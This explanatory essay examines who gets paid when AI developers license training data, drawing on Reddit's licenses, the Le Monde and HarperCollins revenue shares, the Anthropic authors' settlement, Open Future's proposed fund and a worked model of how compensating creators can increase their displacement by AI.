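When a developer needs data that doesn't exist yet, it commissions the work. If Mercor hires the experts by the hour, the developer pays Mercor for recruiting and checking, on top of the experts' pay.

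The most common exchange involves no money. People use a free chatbot or social network, and the company gets the right to train on what they type. It is doubtful that the free service is payment for the training data, though, when users can opt out of training and still get the same service.

### Why developers started paying

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly reported data arrangements. Four date from before 2023, 16 from 2023 and 42 from 2024. The list stops partway through 2025.

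Lawsuits are one reason for the increase. The New York Times sued OpenAI, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, and a group of news publishers sued Cohere, all for using their work in AI. While courts were still deciding whether training on copyrighted work was legal, a license also protected developers in case the courts ruled that it wasn't.

Websites were also restricting access to their text. A site can post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 websites whose text appears in AI training collections. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions had spread to at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and to at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Cloudflare,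 whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025.

A crawler can ignore robots.txt, so using it to block crawlers mostly helps owners who can also sue or put their pages behind a login. Developers were also running out of free text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas estimate that the public internet has around 15 trillion tokens, fewer than the largest typical training sets already contain.

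### Two counts of who gets paid

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025, using company announcements, filings and press reports. They found that seven paid the people who created the data and the other 17 paid only intermediaries. The seven are the HarperCollins and Le Monde deals, two music deals, two video deals, and Mercor's commissioned work.

Their own table has a plain "no" for paying creators in only nine of the 17 cases. Three are unclear, and others are partial, variable or not applicable. One of the 17 is Anthropic's settlement with authors, who did get money. The list also includes transactions that are not really purchases of training data, such as Salesforce's $8 billion takeover of the software company Informatica.

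Jia and colleagues compiled a list of 73 arrangements from public sources, checked it against other lists, and found that only six mentioned sharing revenue with contributors. The six include Adobe's payments to stock photographers and ElevenLabs' payments to voice actors. Another two of the six are with the AI search companies Perplexity and ProRata, which share revenue with news publishers, so the journalists may get nothing.

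The count also misses some payments. It records no revenue share for Le Monde, although Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report one. It also records none for eight deals with the photo library Shutterstock, which has a fund that pays contributors for data licensing. Adding these nine deals would raise the count to 15 of 73. Between 8% and 29% of known deals pay something to creators, depending on the list and the counting rules.

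How much creators receive is largely unknown. Jia and colleagues add up $677.3 million from 15 deals and conclude that creators' royalties are almost zero. But the royalty figure comes from a single deal, in which HarperCollins authors get $2,500 a book, and the amounts for the other five revenue-sharing deals are not public. The total also combines one year of Google's payments to Reddit with five years of OpenAI's payments to News Corp. Both studies cover many of the same deals and miss the private ones, and Jia and colleagues warn that their list leans towards large, English-language and American agreements.

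Jia and colleagues trace the problem partly to lost records. Developers cannot pay people they can't identify, and the paper cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% left out license information. They propose a marketplace that would record each contributor, test samples of the data on small models before a sale, and set the price by the expected improvement. They have not built it, and they admit that people whose data is easy to replace might still compete the price down to almost nothing.

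### Reddit's users and Reddit's revenue

Google pays Reddit $60 million a year to license posts written by Reddit's users. OpenAI signed its own deal with Reddit in 2024 for an undisclosed sum. Reddit paid its users nothing from these licenses, and it didn't have to ask them because users accept terms that let the company license their posts to others.

By early 2024, Reddit had signed data licenses worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. Jia and colleagues write that Reddit had "banked" this sum, but it had yet to earn most of it. According to its annual report, at the end of 2025 Reddit had $143.7 million in signed contracts that it had not yet counted as revenue, mostly for long-term content licenses.

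Reddit reports its licensing income under "other revenue," which came to $36 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *reddit hits 116m users as google search traffic remains flat*. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) puts other revenue a year later at $48 million, out of total revenue of $895 million. Rijo's figures imply about $166 million over the four quarters to September 2026. If all of it came from licenses and Reddit divided it equally among its 130 million daily users, each would get about $1.27 a year.

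That is too little to change anyone's life, and Reddit's users also have no say over who buys their data or on what terms. Platforms can also expand their rights to use data after people have joined. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that quietly changing terms of service to allow AI training could be deceptive. Jia and colleagues report that Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta changed theirs anyway.

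Reddit has more bargaining power than its users and has started to use it. StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Reddit executives were reconsidering the Google license in July. Google's AI Overviews answer questions on the search page, so fewer people click through to Reddit. The dispute was still worrying investors when Reddit published its second-quarter results, according to eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*.

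The visitors are worth more to Reddit than Google's license. Rijo reports that logged-in users account for more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. The rest, from visitors who aren't logged in, could be as much as $580 million a year, nearly ten times what Google pays. Reddit warned in October that its daily audience could shrink by a low double-digit percentage by the end of the year if search traffic kept falling.

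*Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit would begin testing a login-only version, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, so developers would have to license new posts or do without them. But all the money would still go to Reddit, and readers would lose open access. If Ruth's forum did the same, someone just diagnosed with epilepsy would need an account to read her posts.

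### When the people who made the data get paid

The French newspaper Le Monde gives its journalists 25% of what it earns from its deals with OpenAI and Perplexity. A 2019 French law entitles publishers to payment when online services reuse their articles, and journalists to a fair share of that payment. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit the size of the Le Monde journalists' share to union pressure. News Corp's journalists got no share of its OpenAI deal, and American employers normally own the copyright in what their staff write.

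HarperCollins splits the $5,000 it receives for each book equally with the author. It asked authors to opt in because they usually keep their copyright, and a publisher may not have the right to license a book for AI training without their consent. Academic publishers often take over the copyright, and then they don't need to ask. Taylor & Francis licensed its publications to Microsoft for $10 million, reportedly without its authors' knowledge, but Cambridge University Press invited 20,000 authors to opt in.

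Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with a group of authors is the largest payment to creators so far. The authors sued because Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies of books. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books could be fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission, but that it did not cover a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to delete the files and pay about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

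So authors got money because of how Anthropic obtained their books, not because it trained on them. A developer that bought a copy of each book and scanned it might owe nothing under the same ruling. The settlement also covered only books with a registered copyright, because American law allows large fixed damages only for registered works. Publishers register books routinely, but hardly anyone registers a forum post. Ruth might have received a check if she had published a memoir, but she would get nothing for the 300,000 words she wrote on a forum.

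Experts who write examples through Mercor have the simplest claim to payment because they have a contract for their time. They get paid whether or not the data improves the model. The survey of American data workers showed that people with more common skills often earn little under the same kind of arrangement.

| Payment | Who got the money | What the claim rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's licenses | Reddit | Its terms of service and its control over access |
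| News Corp's license | News Corp | Copyright in its journalists' work |
| Le Monde's licenses | Le Monde, with 25% for its journalists | Publishers' rights, French law on sharing them, and a union |
| HarperCollins's license | Author and publisher, half each | The author's copyright |
| Anthropic's settlement | Authors and publishers | Copyright infringement through piracy |
| Mercor's projects | Experts, after Mercor's charge | A contract for work |

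None of these payments depended on whether the data was personal. Reddit's posts contain a lot of personal data, but the people they describe have no part in the sale.

### Where personal data comes in

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a license worth $200 million over three years for anonymized medical and genetic records held by Tempus, an American health data company. The patients were paid nothing. Privacy laws generally don't cover records that no longer identify anyone, so anonymizing the records protects patients' identities but also removes their strongest legal claim.

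Lawsuits over personal data have led to large payments. Jia and colleagues cite Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas over biometric data and its $725 million settlement over Cambridge Analytica, each larger than the $677.3 million they found in disclosed data deals. Texas kept the money from the first settlement, while Facebook users shared the second. Both were compensation for alleged misuse, and neither set a price for training on people's data. So far, companies have paid for personal data mainly as a penalty, while copyright and contracts have set the prices for training data.

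### Paying creators who are too small to license

Open Future, a European think tank, argues in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) that licensing works only between the largest developers and the largest copyright holders, so a better market for licenses would not reach Ruth. It proposes that companies selling access to AI models in the EU pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund. In exchange, copyright holders would lose the right to opt their publicly available work out of training. Paywalled content would stay outside the system, and its owners could still license it.

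In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this proposal replaces a property rule with a liability rule, since developers could use public text without asking but would have to pay a set rate. Creators could not sign away their claim to payment, even by accepting a platform's terms of service. Collecting societies, which already distribute royalties to musicians and writers, would distribute most of the money. Libraries, archives and public broadcasters would also receive a fixed share.

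Ruth would probably have to join a collecting society to receive anything, and payments for forum posts would be tiny. She would lose her copyright opt-out, but the proposal would not affect her right to object under data protection law. Her brother would have no claim on the fund because he wrote nothing. Open Future consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs on the plan and has not set the rate or the size of each share.

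Intermediaries may also hurt the buyer. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) compares a platform that buys content directly from creators with one that buys through a data broker. In the model, creators know their own costs and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer does best by tailoring its offers. Creators can learn from large public contracts how much the broker and the platform value the work, so tailoring becomes impossible, and the platform and society as a whole end up worse off. But the model assumes that direct purchases cost nothing to arrange, and Google could hardly negotiate with every person who has posted on Reddit.

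### Could paying creators cost them their customers?

In March 2026 the European Parliament called for creators to be paid when their work is used to train AI and to be able to opt out. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model what such a rule could do on a platform like Shutterstock, which sells both photographers' pictures and AI images. In their model, creators earn more but lose customers to AI.

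Suppose a platform has 1,000 customers, who each want at most one picture, and two photographers with different styles. A picture by the better photographer is worth $7 to a customer whose taste it fits perfectly, and one by the weaker photographer is worth $4. Customers' tastes are spread evenly between the two styles, and a picture loses up to $10 of its value the further it is from a customer's taste. An AI image can match any taste. Its quality is the average of the two photographers', so it is worth $5.50 to everyone. (These are the values from one of Luo and colleagues' own illustrations, converted to dollars.)

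The platform sets one price for both photographers' pictures and another for AI images. Photographers get 30% of the sales of their own pictures and have fixed costs of staying on the platform, $52 for the weaker one and $90 for the better one. Luo and colleagues compare two rules:

- Without compensation, anyone who sells on the platform must let it train on their pictures, and the platform keeps all the AI revenue.
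- With compensation, photographers may refuse training, and those who agree split 30% of the AI revenue equally.

Without compensation, the platform has to protect the weaker photographer's sales. If she earns less than $52 she will leave and take her pictures with her, and the AI will get worse. When AI images cost exactly what they are worth, she sells to everyone who values her picture above its price, so the platform needs a price P (in units of $10) at which

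0.3 × (0.4 − P) × P = 0.0052

The left side is her income per customer on the platform, and the right side is her cost. The highest price that satisfies this is about 0.351, or $3.51. At that price she sells 49 pictures, and 30% of the revenue is $52.

With compensation, the photographer's share of the AI revenue is far more than she needs. The platform no longer has to keep her pictures cheap, so it raises the price of photographers' pictures to $6.25 and steers customers to AI images.

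| | Before AI | AI without compensation | AI with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI image | None sold | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Customers of the weaker photographer | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the better photographer | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of AI | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
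| Better photographer's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |
| Platform's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Customers' benefit, after paying | $981 | $621 | $28 |

The AI is equally good and costs the same under both rules. Only the platform's incentive to keep photographers' pictures affordable has changed. The weaker photographer stops selling pictures and supplies training data instead, earning about fifteen times as much.

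Compensation makes the two photographers a combined $1,250 or so better off. About $590 of that comes from customers and $400 from the platform. The remaining $255 or so is a net gain, because AI images fit customers' tastes better. Consumers in Jones and Tonetti's model also paid for their data income through higher prices, but here the people who get paid are not the customers.

In this example, the platform earns less when it compensates photographers, so it would do so only if the law required it. It might pay voluntarily if photographers had higher costs, because keeping them through sales would mean charging much less for their pictures. As AI improves, the price of photographers' pictures stays the same without compensation, but with compensation it keeps rising until every customer buys from the AI and both photographers earn only their share of its revenue.

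The result depends on creators being able to take their training data with them when they leave. Luo and colleagues note that this assumption fits licenses that must be renewed, or platforms that need a constant supply of new work. A platform that can keep old pictures forever has less reason to protect creators' sales even when no rule requires it to pay them, so such a rule would cause less additional displacement. AI training on old web text is closer to this case.

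The model's assumption of only two photographers matters even more. The platform needs both of them, and half of the creators' pool is a good income. With a million photographers, the platform could do without any one of them, and an equal share would be worth very little. Freepik's three cents an image is probably a better guide to what a typical contributor could expect. The model also holds the quality of creators' work fixed, so it can't show whether they would keep taking good pictures once nobody bought them.

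Splitting the AI revenue equally also favors the weaker photographer. If the platform paid according to how much each photographer's work improved the AI, she would still lose all her customers but receive less. If her pictures contributed very little, her share might not cover her costs. She can keep some customers, however, if prompting the AI takes enough effort that they go back to buying her pictures.

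Ruth never sold her posts, so being paid for them could not make her lose customers in this way. Reddit's position is more similar, since Google pays for Reddit's posts while its AI Overviews draw away Reddit's readers. But Google doesn't set Reddit's prices, and Reddit can still put its new posts behind a login.
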